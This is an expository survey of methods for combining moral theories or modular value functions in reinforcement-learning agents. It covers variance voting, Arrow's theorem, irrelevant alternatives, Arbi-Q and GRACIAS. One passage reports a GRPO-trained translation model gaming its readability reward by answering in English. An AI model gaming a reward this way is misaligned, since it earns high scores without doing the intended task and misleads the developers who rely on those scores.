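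Another argument for equalising variance is that it gives the theories equal voting power. Suppose nobody knows how credence will be divided among the theories, and one theory then gains a tiny amount. The chance that this changes the decision between two options is proportional to the difference between the theory's scores for them. The benefit of changing the decision, measured by the theory's scores, is proportional to the same difference. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average of these squares over pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Under some assumptions about symmetry and ignorance, MacAskill and colleagues prove that equalising variance is the only rescaling that gives every theory the same expected benefit. Counting only the chance of changing the decision would instead favour equalising the average absolute difference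 between pairs of options.

### Rival ways of rescaling

Sepielli and Sen had earlier mentioned equalising simpler quantities, as counterexamples to the claim that equal ranges are uniquely fair. Sepielli's was the gap between a theory's best score and its mean, and Sen's was the gap between its mean and its worst score. Equalising either gap treats mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory scores nine options 0 and one −10, and its mirror image scores nine options 0 and one +10. The first theory's best score is 1 above its mean, while the second's is 9 above. Equalising these gaps would make each point on the first theory's scale count nine times as much as a point on the second's.

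Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range within each decision. MacAskill and colleagues object that equal ranges favour theories that sort everything into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range across all decisions, a lie counts as much as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

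An example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose there are 100 equally common options. Utilitarianism scores one option 100, one −100, 49 at 1 and 49 at −1. The ban scores the 50 permitted options 0 and the 50 forbidden options −1. The agent must choose between a forbidden option that utilitarianism scores at 1 and a permitted option that it scores at −1. The table gives the credence in utilitarianism needed for the forbidden option to win.

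| Quantity made equal | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.99 |
| Variance | 0.93 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.83 |
| Average deviation from the median | 0.75 |

Equal variance reduces the ban's advantage, but much of it remains because squaring gives the two extreme options heavy weight. MacAskill and colleagues say that intuition about cases does not settle which of the last three measures is best, and they rely on the two formal arguments instead.

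They also prefer to rescale across all decisions rather than within each one. Rescaling within each decision prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more serious than others. It can also produce cycles, because with two options it is equivalent to a majority vote weighted by credence.

One objection to giving theories equal say is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that most decisions matter little, an agent that scales up the theory's values may misrepresent it. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it matters more clearly if there is no fact about how theories compare, or if the aim is to stop an improbable theory with enormous stakes from dominating. Szabo and Modgil's claim that a ban on torture may really carry higher stakes than utilitarianism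 directly challenges variance voting, which would remove such a difference in stakes if the difference applied to all of a theory's scores.

Variance voting prevents the simplest kind of exaggeration, because inflating all of a theory's rewards doesn't change its votes. But misreporting *which* decisions matter would still work. Suppose two theories disagree about two decisions and have equal stakes in both. The theory with 0.45 credence loses both. If it were falsely reported as indifferent about one, its vote on the other would rise from 1 to √2 (about 1.41), and it would win that decision by 0.64 to 0.55. The arbitrator prevents this only because it reads the Q-functions directly.

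### When the variances do not settle

If the variances stay constant, the arbitrator adds Q-values with fixed weights C_i/σ_i. Russell and Zimdars's result for fixed weights then applies, so Variance-Sarsa converges if the variances do. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments the variances converged, apart from some oscillation around an equilibrium in the guard problem. The researchers think a decreasing learning rate might stop this oscillation.

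They also constructed a Markov decision process in which the variances cannot settle. Two theories have equal credence, and the agent starts in a state where one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. Theory 1 values going to state 1 at 0 and going to state 2 at 100, while theory 2 has the opposite values. In each of these two states, the theories agree on which action is better but differ on how much better it is. In state 1, the better action is worth 4 more than the other under theory 1 and 20 more under theory 2. In state 2, these figures are swapped.

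Suppose the agent currently goes to state 1. It visits the starting state and state 1 equally often, so the average variances are

σ₁² = (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252

σ₂² = (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300.

At the start, each theory's Q-values are 50 above and below their mean. Theory 1 has the smaller variance, so its vote is slightly stronger (1.413 against 1.387), and the agent switches to state 2. There the variances swap, so theory 2's vote is stronger and the agent switches back, repeating this cycle forever.

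MacAskill and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. If the scale depends on the options a decision-maker currently expects to face, choosing an option can change the scale and make the decision-maker wish it had chosen differently. They therefore propose using fixed probabilities of facing each decision, based on what the decision-maker would have believed before any experience. Variance-Sarsa instead uses the states the agent visits under its current policy, and these change when the policy does.

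Ecoffet and Lehman's proposed repair, Variance-PG, keeps the same votes but uses them to adjust a policy that can choose actions at random. The update moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

[ Σ_i C_i ( Q_i(s,a) − μ_i(s) ) / √(σ_i² + ε) ] ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s),

which makes actions with larger total votes more probable. In the example, an agent that goes to each state half the time gives both theories a variance of 1,276. Their votes then cancel exactly, so nothing pushes the agent away from this policy. Ecoffet and Lehman expect Variance-PG to converge in every case if training is perfect, but they neither proved this nor tested it.

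A designer could instead calculate the variances over a fixed sample of states. This would stop the cycle in the example, because the Q-values there do not depend on the first choice. In general, Q-values depend on the policy, so the variances could still change. The designer would also have to decide which states to include in the sample.

### Excessive sensitivity to stakes

Since a converged variance voting agent uses fixed weights, a large enough stake can outweigh any finite objection. With the standard deviations from the classic trolley problem and only 1% credence in utilitarianism, the agent would divert the trolley once there were more than 515 people on the track. This is reasonable if the deontological theory allows a harm to be outweighed, but not if it forbids the harm however large the benefit.

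Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse this weakness in agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Their fixed linear policy takes the task action with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)),

where u_T and u_C are the stakes for the task and the rule, and θ_T and θ_C are fixed weights. If θ_T is above zero, this probability approaches one as the task's stakes grow, even in situations where people never reward breaking the rule. In their words, such a policy "can be bought". Setting θ_T to zero avoids this, but then the agent never takes the task action more than half the time, even where people usually want it to.

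Better weights do not solve the problem. In a numerical example with 144 situations, people never reward the task action in the 60 situations where the rule's stakes are 2 or higher. Brennan and colleagues chose the two weights that best fitted the whole environment, but when the rule's stakes were 2.5, the resulting policy still broke the rule more than half the time once the task's stakes passed 3.4. A policy that instead learned how often people rewarded each action in each situation came much closer to what people wanted, but it needed about 139 experiences of every situation. This method also requires people who can supply the right rewards, and a designer who is uncertain about morality may not have such people.

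Brennan and colleagues do not study variance voting, which differs in two important ways from what they do study. A variance voting agent always takes the winning action, rather than taking it with some probability, so it obeys the rule completely until the stakes reach the threshold. Its weights also adjust during training, so if enormous stakes are common, they raise the theory's variance and weaken its votes.

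This adjustment gives little protection against rare decisions with enormous stakes. Suppose a two-action decision makes up a fraction p of the states the agent visits. A theory's average variance is at least p times its variance in that decision, so its vote there cannot exceed 1/√p. If the decision comes up once in 10,000 states and the theory assigns equal value to all actions in every other state, its vote is 100. With 1% credence, that theory narrowly outvotes a theory with 99% credence that votes at its typical strength of 1. Variance voting therefore limits how far an improbable theory can dominate, but the limit is loose for rare, high-stakes decisions, which a designer may worry about most. A hard prohibition on certain actions would hold at any stakes, though Brennan and colleagues point out that a mistaken prohibition can be harmful too.

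### Tests outside the trolley grids

Nobody seems to have tested variance voting between moral theories in a larger environment. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) address a related subject in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They had a language model judge actions from five moral perspectives, including consequentialism, deontology and care ethics, and used the combined judgements as a reward for a reinforcement learning agent. In one task, the agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies without waking sleeping ones. In the other, it drives on a five-lane road and should rescue trapped grandmothers without hitting other cars.

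Dubey and colleagues compared their way of combining the judgements with a majority vote, the mean and the maximum. Their method did best on most of the secondary goals, though not on avoiding lane changes. The experiments provide no direct evidence about variance voting, because Dubey and colleagues' method gives less weight to perspectives that conflict with the rest, whereas variance voting weights theories by their credence. Each perspective also had to divide a total of 1 among the available actions, which removes differences in scale and most information about how much one decision matters compared with another.

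The closest tests of the formula come from training language models on several rewards. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. The usual practice with several rewards is to add them before comparing answers, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) instead subtract each reward's mean within the group and divide by its standard deviation before adding. They prove that changing a reward's units then does not affect how the answers rank.

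They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it answered in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. With separate rescaling, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model acting as judge rated these translations better than the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO. The other two models also did better with separate rescaling.

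Several later projects used similar methods. *GDPO* (2026) adds a further rescaling across the whole training batch, and reports better results than GRPO on the format and correctness of a model's calls to software tools. *BalCapRL* (2026) applies separate rescaling to image captions, and *Decomposer* (2026) applies it to turning music into programs.

These results show that rescaling can stop one reward from dominating another, but they don't test the part of variance voting that makes it sensitive to stakes. Ichihara and colleagues rescale rewards within a single prompt, so a reward has the same spread whether the answers differ slightly or enormously. In noisy tasks, the spread they measure also includes random noise. In one experiment, the model chose among 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Rescaling each reward separately helped largely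 by reducing the influence of the noisiest one. Variance voting uses Q-values, which average out such noise, so a large variance means that a theory assigns very different values to different actions.

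## Irrelevant alternatives and the limits on any voting rule

Variance voting divides each theory's Q-values by their usual spread. That spread depends on every available action, so adding one the agent would never take can change how it chooses between two others. Economists call such an action an irrelevant alternative. Borda counts and W-learning have the same weakness, and Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a voting rule can avoid it only by giving up something else a designer is likely to want.

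### Two conditions with one name

Writers use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different requirements, which need separate names here.

- *Menu independence*: if the agent chooses A when it could have chosen B, making C available should not lead it to choose B.
- *Pairwise independence*: whether the rule ranks A above B should depend only on how each voter compares A with B, whatever the voters think of C.

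Menu independence is about a change in the available actions while the voters' opinions stay the same, and pairwise independence is about the reverse. Ecoffet and Lehman use menu independence, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses pairwise independence, now the standard version. Simpkins and Isbell word their condition in terms of availability, requiring that each value's preference between A and B not depend on whether C is available. But they say its purpose is to stop a value from influencing the choice by misreporting its ranking, which is a reason for wanting pairwise independence.

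The confusion goes back to Kenneth Arrow, the economist who made the condition famous in 1951. Arrow gave the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's preferences change in this example. One option becomes unavailable, so the example supports menu independence, whereas Arrow's theorem uses pairwise independence.

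Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a designer ranks every action the agent could ever have with a single Borda count, and the agent always takes the highest-ranked action available. This rule has menu independence because making another action available never changes the order of the others. It lacks pairwise independence because a change in where one value ranks C can alter the scores of A and B, and so their order. Suppose instead that an agent uses FindFood's ranking when it has two actions and AvoidWolf's when it has three. This rule has pairwise independence because a single value's ranking determines the order for any fixed list of actions. It lacks menu independence because adding a third action switches the agent to AvoidWolf's ranking, which can reverse the order of the first two.

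The two conditions coincide when the arbitrator uses information only about the available actions. If only A and B are available, its choice can depend only on how the voters compare A with B, and menu independence extends this to longer lists of actions. The difference between the conditions therefore matters most for arbitrators that also use information from other situations, as variance voting does.

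### Reversals without any change of mind

Suppose a theory with credence 0.6 ranks A above B, and a theory with credence 0.4 ranks B above A. A Borda count gives each action one point for every action ranked below it, weighted by credence, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. When a third action, C, becomes available, the first theory ranks the actions A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| | Theory with 0.6 | Theory with 0.4 | Total |
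|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B now wins, although neither theory has changed how it ranks A against B, and both rank C below B. The second theory places C between B and A, which doubles the gap between B and A in its ranking. The first theory places C below both, so the gap in its ranking stays the same.

The count also lacks pairwise independence. If the second theory ranked the actions B, A, C, then A would win by 1.6 to 1.4, so a voter who wants B can make B win by ranking A last. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he intended the scheme for honest people.

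W-learning can reverse a choice in a different way. Consider two values with these Q-values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Value 2 | 0 | 2 | −10 |

If only A and B are available, value 1 proposes A and stands to lose 3, while value 2 proposes B and stands to lose 2, so the agent takes A. When C becomes available, value 1 proposes C, which is worth 0.1 more to it than A. Value 2 now stands to lose 12 and value 1 only 3.1, so the agent takes B. Value 1 ends up with 0 instead of 3 because C is slightly better for it than A, and W-learning gives it no way to fall back on its second choice. Adding up the Q-values would still have selected A, with totals of 3 for A, 2 for B and −6.9 for C.

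Humphrys's rule, which minimizes the largest loss, also keeps A here, but it fails in another case. Suppose C is instead worth −10 to value 1 and 4 to value 2. Before C is available, the largest loss is 2 under A and 3 under B, so the agent takes A. Once C is available, value 2 loses 4 under A and only 2 under B. The largest losses are then 4 for A, 3 for B and 13 for C, so the agent switches to B.

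Even adding raw Q-values can fail over a sequence of actions if the Q-functions have the illusion of control. The agent that lied for nothing would not have lied if pushing had been impossible, so the availability of an action it never took changed its earlier choice. Policy-following Q-values prevent this reversal.

### The doomsday trolley

Ecoffet and Lehman tested variance voting for this problem by adding a third option to their classic trolley grid. The agent can still switch the trolley onto one person or do nothing and let it hit X people, but it can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms many people. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1, doing nothing −X and doomsday −300. Under deontology, the scores are −1, 0 and −10. Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained agent never chose it. But the agent now did nothing in many combinations of X and credence where it had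 previously switched.

The votes at X = 10 with equal credences show how this happens. This example simplifies the grid to its one real decision and spreads X evenly from 1 to 10, as in training.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without doomsday* | | | |
| Utilitarian vote | 1.73 | −1.73 | |
| Deontological vote | −1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Weighted total | 0.37 | −0.37 | |
| *With doomsday* | | | |
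| Utilitarian vote | 0.73 | 0.67 | −1.40 |
| Deontological vote | 0.59 | 0.82 | −1.41 |
| Weighted total | 0.66 | 0.74 | −1.41 |

Adding the doomsday option raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2.60 to about 140, a factor of 54, and the deontological one from 0.5 to 4.5, a factor of 9. The utilitarian preference for switching over doing nothing therefore shrinks from 3.46 votes to 0.06, while the opposing deontological preference shrinks only from 2 votes to 0.22. As a result, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.37 to about 0.78, or from 0.57 to 0.89 with five people on the track.

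Ecoffet and Lehman also describe the effect in terms of voting power. Both theories now use some of their power to oppose doomsday, but utilitarianism uses more and has less left for the other two actions. Oddly, this means utilitarianism loses influence as its score for doomsday falls. If doomsday scored −3,000 under utilitarianism instead of −300, switching at X = 10 would require a credence of 0.97.

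The doomsday option also affects decisions where it is not available, because the arbitrator averages each theory's variance over all the states the agent visits. Suppose the agent faces many trolley problems and only some include the doomsday option. In the problems *without* it, the credence needed to switch at X = 10 is as follows.

| Share of problems that include doomsday | Credence needed where it is absent |
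|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.77 |

The rare doomsday option changes the weights in every state, so a designer who compares the agent's choices with and without it in a single state, while holding the variances fixed, would miss the effect.

### Why deleting bad actions is not a general cure

Doomsday is a dominated action, meaning that every theory prefers some other action to it. A designer could delete dominated actions before calculating the variances, which would bring the threshold back to 0.37. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that doomsday would no longer be dominated if a third theory preferred it, however little credence that theory had. If such a theory had a credence of 0.1% and were indifferent between the other two actions, doomsday would return to the calculation and the threshold at X = 10 would again be about 0.78.

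Deletion also leaves in place actions that one value ranks highly but the agent never takes. It would fix the Borda example, where both theories rank C below B, but not the W-learning example, where value 1 ranks C first. Ecoffet and Lehman mention, but do not develop, another possibility: calculating the variances only over actions that the current policy takes. This is difficult because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, which leaves no spread to measure.

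In Ecoffet and Lehman's test, the doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, whether votes had absolute or quadratic costs. This makes sense because neither theory favored doomsday, so neither had to use votes to block it. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting is menu-independent in general, but offer no proof.

The earlier example of draining a rival's vote budget gives some reason to doubt it, because in that example an action the agent never takes can decide a later vote. The doomsday test could not reveal this problem because both theories opposed doomsday.

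### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule can turn several people's rankings into one overall ranking while satisfying a short list of conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, these are:

- the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings
- it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle
- if everyone ranks A above B, so does the rule
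- no one person's strict preferences always prevail
- the rule has pairwise independence.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five if there are more than two options. The theorem covers rules that take only rankings as input. Q-functions also contain the sizes of preferences, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that sizes do not remove the impossibility unless one can also compare them between people.

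Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, brought this line of argument to reinforcement learning. As Simpkins and Isbell restate the result, an ideal arbitrator would have five properties:

- *Universality*: it can handle any set of values.
- *Unanimity*: if every value prefers A, the agent takes A.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, in the wording described above.
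- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one value's Q-values by a positive constant does not affect the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no value gets its way all the time.

No arbitrator can have all five if the agent has three or more actions. The bunny can move in four directions, so this result applies to it.

### How the conditions collide

The argument treats each value as a voter, its Q-values in the current state as that voter's preferences, and the arbitrator as the voting rule.

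Pairwise independence and scale invariance together remove all information about the strength of preferences. Under pairwise independence, an arbitrator comparing A with B may use only each value's Q-values for those two actions. Suppose FindFood's are 3 and 0. If changing FindFood's units and zero point must not affect the choice, then 3 and 0 are equivalent to 0.001 and 0, or to 8 and 7. The arbitrator can tell only which number is larger. A third action would allow it to compare the sizes of gaps, since Q-values of 10, 9 and 0 differ from 10, 1 and 0 in any units, but pairwise independence rules out using a third action.

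This step requires slightly more than scale invariance as Simpkins and Isbell word it, because adding a constant to one value's Q-values must also leave the choice unchanged. Suppose all the Q-values are positive and the arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the largest product. If action A is worth 4 to the first value and 1 to the second, and action B is worth 1 and 3, A wins by 4 to 3. Multiplying either value's Q-values by ten doesn't change the winner, but adding 10 to the first value's Q-values makes the products 14 for A and 33 for B, so B wins. A product rule therefore needs a meaningful zero for each value, much as the Nash bargaining formula needs a disagreement point.

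Universality lets us choose any rankings, so take the two from the Borda example, where value 1 ranks the actions A, B, C and value 2 ranks them B, C, A. The values differ on A and B, so suppose the arbitrator matches value 1 and ranks A above B. Both values rank B above C, so by unanimity the arbitrator does too. To be consistent, it must then rank A above C. But value 1 ranks A above C and value 2 ranks C above A, so the arbitrator matches value 1 again.

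By pairwise independence, the arbitrator must rank A above C whenever value 1 prefers A and value 2 prefers C, regardless of where they rank B. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that value 1's preference prevails for every pair of actions, which makes it a dictator. If the arbitrator had followed value 2 at the start, value 2 would be the dictator. Ranking A and B as tied does not avoid this result, because A would still rank above C, and the same reasoning would then show that value 1's preference prevails for every pair, including A and B, which contradicts the tie. The proof for more than two values is longer.

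An agent only has to pick one action, so it does not need a full ranking. But if its choices are menu-independent, meaning that adding an action never reverses an earlier choice, it always chooses as though it were working down a single fixed list. Relaxing the demand for consistency gains little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the rule's *strict* preferences have to be consistent, and Arrow's other conditions hold, there is a group of voters that decides whenever all its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference.

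Adding up raw Q-values escapes the argument at the step where sizes disappear. The rule ranks A above B when

Σ_i [ Q_i(s,A) − Q_i(s,B) ] > 0,

which uses only A and B but depends on how large each difference is. It has unanimity and both kinds of independence (as long as the Q-values themselves stay the same), and no value always prevails. What it lacks, as the bunny's changes of direction showed, is scale invariance.

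Ecoffet and Lehman summarise Arrow's theorem as showing that any deterministic voting system with unanimity and menu independence must be a dictatorship. This needs qualifying because the theorem doesn't cover every use of numbers. Adding raw Q-values meets these conditions without being a dictatorship. The theorem applies to variance voting because that method is also meant to ignore the theories' units.

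### Which condition to give up

Russell and Zimdars in effect gave up scale invariance, since their arbitrator picks the action with the largest summed Q-value. This does no harm if one team writes all the rewards in the same units. Simpkins and Isbell consider scale invariance the crucial property, because without it programmers cannot combine parts they wrote separately.

A shared set of grades, which is weaker than a full common scale, may be enough. If each theory grades actions as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, the arbitrator can pick the action with the highest median grade. Adding doomsday doesn't change the other actions' grades, and no theory is a dictator when there are three or more with equal weight. But the grades must mean the same thing under every theory. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if voters may set very different thresholds, grades contain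 no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies again. Choosing by median can also reject a compromise. With three equally credible theories, an action graded good, good and terrible beats one that all three grade acceptable.

Another option is to give up universality. Suppose several theories disagree about how fast a car should go, but each ranks speeds lower the further they are from its ideal. With an odd number of equally weighted theories, majority votes between pairs of speeds never form a cycle, and the median theory's ideal beats every other speed. The options in the double trolley problem can also be ordered this way, from pushing the man to switching to doing nothing. But that problem has only two theories, so the weighted median is the option ranked highest by the theory with more credence.

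The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that universality is the wrong requirement for moral values. A person might rank the same options in many ways, but a moral criterion can rank them in only one, so a rule for weighing moral reasons need not handle every combination of rankings. This argument is weaker for an arbitrator that applies one formula to Q-values in every state. Each theory may have a fixed ranking of the actions in each state, but a long task contains many states, and the combination of rankings can vary between them.

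Ecoffet and Lehman report general agreement that unanimity matters more than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which counts in favour of variance voting. They suspect that Nash voting violates unanimity, because competing voters can settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than some other outcome. How much this matters would depend on how often the theories and the task produce such equilibria.

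Bhat and colleagues preferred to relax non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", which has its own goal and decides between the values. A lottery can satisfy the other conditions without a fixed dictator. Ecoffet and Lehman cite work by Sewell and colleagues on lotteries that satisfy all of Arrow's conditions and can also choose compromises. But if a lottery gives a fringe theory a small chance at every step, the agent will probably act on that theory eventually.

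The remaining condition is independence. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting rules without pairwise independence are open to gross manipulation, as the Borda example illustrates. This argument is weaker when the arbitrator reads the Q-functions directly, although a programmer who wanted one value to win could still write its rewards to favour it. Arrow later defended independence on the grounds that nobody can observe people's preferences about options they do not have, but a designer can often calculate those preferences from an agent's Q-functions.

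Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that pairwise independence is unjustifiably strong and that suitably modifying it removes the impossibility. Gerry Mackie objects that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln did not matter, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and opinions of him could reasonably affect the choice between Al Gore and George W. Bush.

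The same interpretation applies to the doomsday scores. At X = 10, utilitarianism scores switching 9 points above doing nothing and 299 points above doomsday. Nine points is small by comparison, so the weaker vote is not obviously a mistake. But no theory favors doomsday, and it seems strange that nine avoidable injuries should count for less because the agent could also have caused hundreds. Anyone who can give the agent a terrible option could also use it to shift influence from one theory to another.

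A designer can keep menu independence without pairwise independence, for example by calculating each theory's variance once over a fixed sample of decisions, which might also help with variances that never settle. Adding an action then does not change the order of the existing actions, as long as their Q-values stay the same. Rescaling all of a theory's rewards, in both the sample and the task, still has no effect on the ranking.

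This is consistent with the theorem, because the comparison between A and B now depends on how the theories score the actions in the sample. The choice of sample therefore matters a great deal. At X = 10, the agent switches with any credence in utilitarianism above 0.37 if none of the sample's trolley problems includes doomsday, but only above 0.78 if they all do. Neither moral theory determines which sample is right.

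## A learned arbitrator with a reward of its own

Non-dictatorship is the one Arrow condition that a designer might give up on purpose. The "benevolent dictator" was an idea without an algorithm until Simpkins and Isbell supplied one, called Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner with its own reward, and it learns which value should determine the action in each state. Hierarchical Q-learning, which Humphrys tested in the house robot, works in much the same way.

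### How Arbi-Q works

The arbitrator has a Q-function Q_A(s,i), which predicts the arbitrator's total future reward if value i chooses the action in state s.

1. The arbitrator picks the value i with the highest Q_A(s,i), or occasionally a random one.
2. The agent carries out the action that value i ranks highest, again with occasional random exceptions.
3. The arbitrator receives its reward r_A, picks a value i′ for the new state s′, and updates its Q-function by Sarsa:

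Q_A(s,i) ← Q_A(s,i) + α ( r_A + γ Q_A(s′,i′) − Q_A(s,i) )

4. Every value updates its own Q-function from its own reward.

A designer can also train the values in advance and let only the arbitrator learn. For the bunny, Simpkins and Isbell used an arbitrator reward called LiveLongProsper, which is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) works through a state where the wolf stands between the bunny and the food. AvoidWolf receives a reward of 0.5 for each safe step.

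| | Towards the food | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Sum, with FindFood's rewards times ten | 7.60 | 7.15 |
| Arbitrator's Q-value | 0.50 | 0.95 |

(Simpkins gives 1.67 instead of 1.57 because of an arithmetic error.) An agent that adds Q-values moves away from the wolf with the original rewards, but walks into it when FindFood's rewards are multiplied by ten. The arbitrator's figures are 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 if FindFood chooses and 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 if AvoidWolf chooses. Neither depends on the scale of FindFood's rewards, so Arbi-Q moves away from the wolf in both cases.

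In the main experiment, Simpkins and Isbell paused learning 100 times during each run to test the agent over 1,000 episodes. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten lowered the adding agent's score but not Arbi-Q's. Arbi-Q did about as well as the adding agent had when the reward scales matched, and it made no difference whether the values learned by Sarsa or Q-learning.

Arbi-Q is robust to scale by design, since it uses only each value's first choice. Its high score is more informative, but the comparison favoured Arbi-Q because its arbitrator learned from the same score that Simpkins and Isbell used to grade the agents, while the adding agent did not receive that score.

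Arbi-Q also loses much of the reduction in table size that separate Q-functions offer, because the arbitrator generally has to observe both the wolf and the food to choose which matters more. Without a simplified state, its table has 15,625 × 2 entries, half as many as a single Q-learner with four actions would need. If there were more values than actions, the arbitrator's table would be larger than the single Q-learner's.

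### Learning weights instead of a winner

Arbi-Q cannot choose a compromise action, because it always takes the action ranked first by the value in control. In the bunny's earlier choice between three first steps, north is worth about 1.1, west 0.95 and east 0.5, measured by LiveLongProsper over two steps. North is best, but neither value ranks it first, so Arbi-Q sends the bunny west.

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a method called GRACIAS. Its arbitrator gives each value a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from state to state, and the agent takes the action with the largest

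Σ w_i(s) Q_i(s,a).

The arbitrator's reward is the overall reward that follows from this action. Arbi-Q is the special case where one value has all the weight, and adding Q-values is the case where all the weights are always equal.

If the bunny's two weights sum to 1, it goes north when FindFood's weight is between 0.17 and 0.64. If a programmer multiplies AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, the range becomes 0.67 to 0.95. The arbitrator then has to learn a new weight, but it can still make the bunny take the best action.

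GRACIAS trains each value's Q-function with Q-learning, so the Q-functions have the illusion of control. Gupta and colleagues accept this because Q-learning works well with experience replay and because they expect the arbitrator to compensate. The arbitrator can compensate in the example of the agent that waits forever between two equal goals. With γ at 0.9, waiting scores 0.9(w₁ + w₂) and going for the first goal scores w₁, so the agent stops waiting once w₁ is more than nine times w₂. An arbitrator that gets no reward for waiting can learn such weights.

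Training is harder than with fixed weights, because the same weights select different actions as the Q-values change. For Q-values stored in a table, Gupta and colleagues prove that training converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions, provided that the arbitrator's learning rate shrinks faster than those of the Q-values. The Q-values can then nearly converge for the current arbitrator before it changes much.

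### Bunny World, Racetrack and Qbert

Gupta and colleagues compared GRACIAS with Arbi-Q, with summed Q-values learned by Q-learning, and with a single deep Q-network trained only on the overall reward. They ran the comparison on a version of the bunny's world, a driving task called Racetrack, and the Atari game Qbert. They trained each agent with five random seeds, tested it over 15 episodes at a time, and published learning curves rather than a table of scores.

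With mismatched reward scales, GRACIAS learned fastest on all three tasks, while Arbi-Q and the adding agent settled on worse behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had chosen these scales because adding did badly on them. They also trained the three divided agents on five sets of scales in Bunny World. GRACIAS did well on all five, and the adding agent scored lower on many. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale but always slow and suboptimal.

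Arbi-Q is weak in Bunny World because it gives complete control to one value at a time. The predator almost always follows the bunny, so the bunny may run into the predator when the food value is in control and does not eat when the predator value is in control. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the learning curves in Simpkins and Isbell's paper have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was orders of magnitude slower there than adding Q-values.

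When the scales matched, the agent that added Q-values did well in Bunny World and at first learned slightly faster than GRACIAS. Fixed weights are enough there because the predator Q-function scores all moves that avoid immediate death equally, so the food Q-function only has to break the tie. In Qbert, the adding agent never learned to play well, although Gupta and colleagues had searched over many reward scales. They think the importance of each value in Qbert changes from state to state, which would make the Qbert result the best evidence for state-dependent weights.

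GRACIAS also learned faster when one value was already trained, and the single network could not use that earlier training. But the single network eventually matched GRACIAS on all three tasks, so dividing up the task sped up learning but did not clearly improve the final behaviour.

### Later work on learned weights

*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to agents whose parts include written rules and logic as well as learned skills. An arbitrator either selects one part or weights them all.

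*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. A learned arbitrator turns a priority p_i from each controller into a weight, e^(p_i) / Σ_j e^(p_j), and the agent carries out the weighted average of the four proposed movements. Averaging movements is riskier than averaging Q-values because if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average may go straight into it. The training objective reduces this risk by favouring weights concentrated on few controllers.

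A fixed rule can be enough when the learners share a goal. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot has a separate learner for each part of its surroundings, and a fixed procedure called the council combines their recommendations. In most of the experiments, the learners' rewards are based on the same overall task, so the council does not have to weigh one goal against another.

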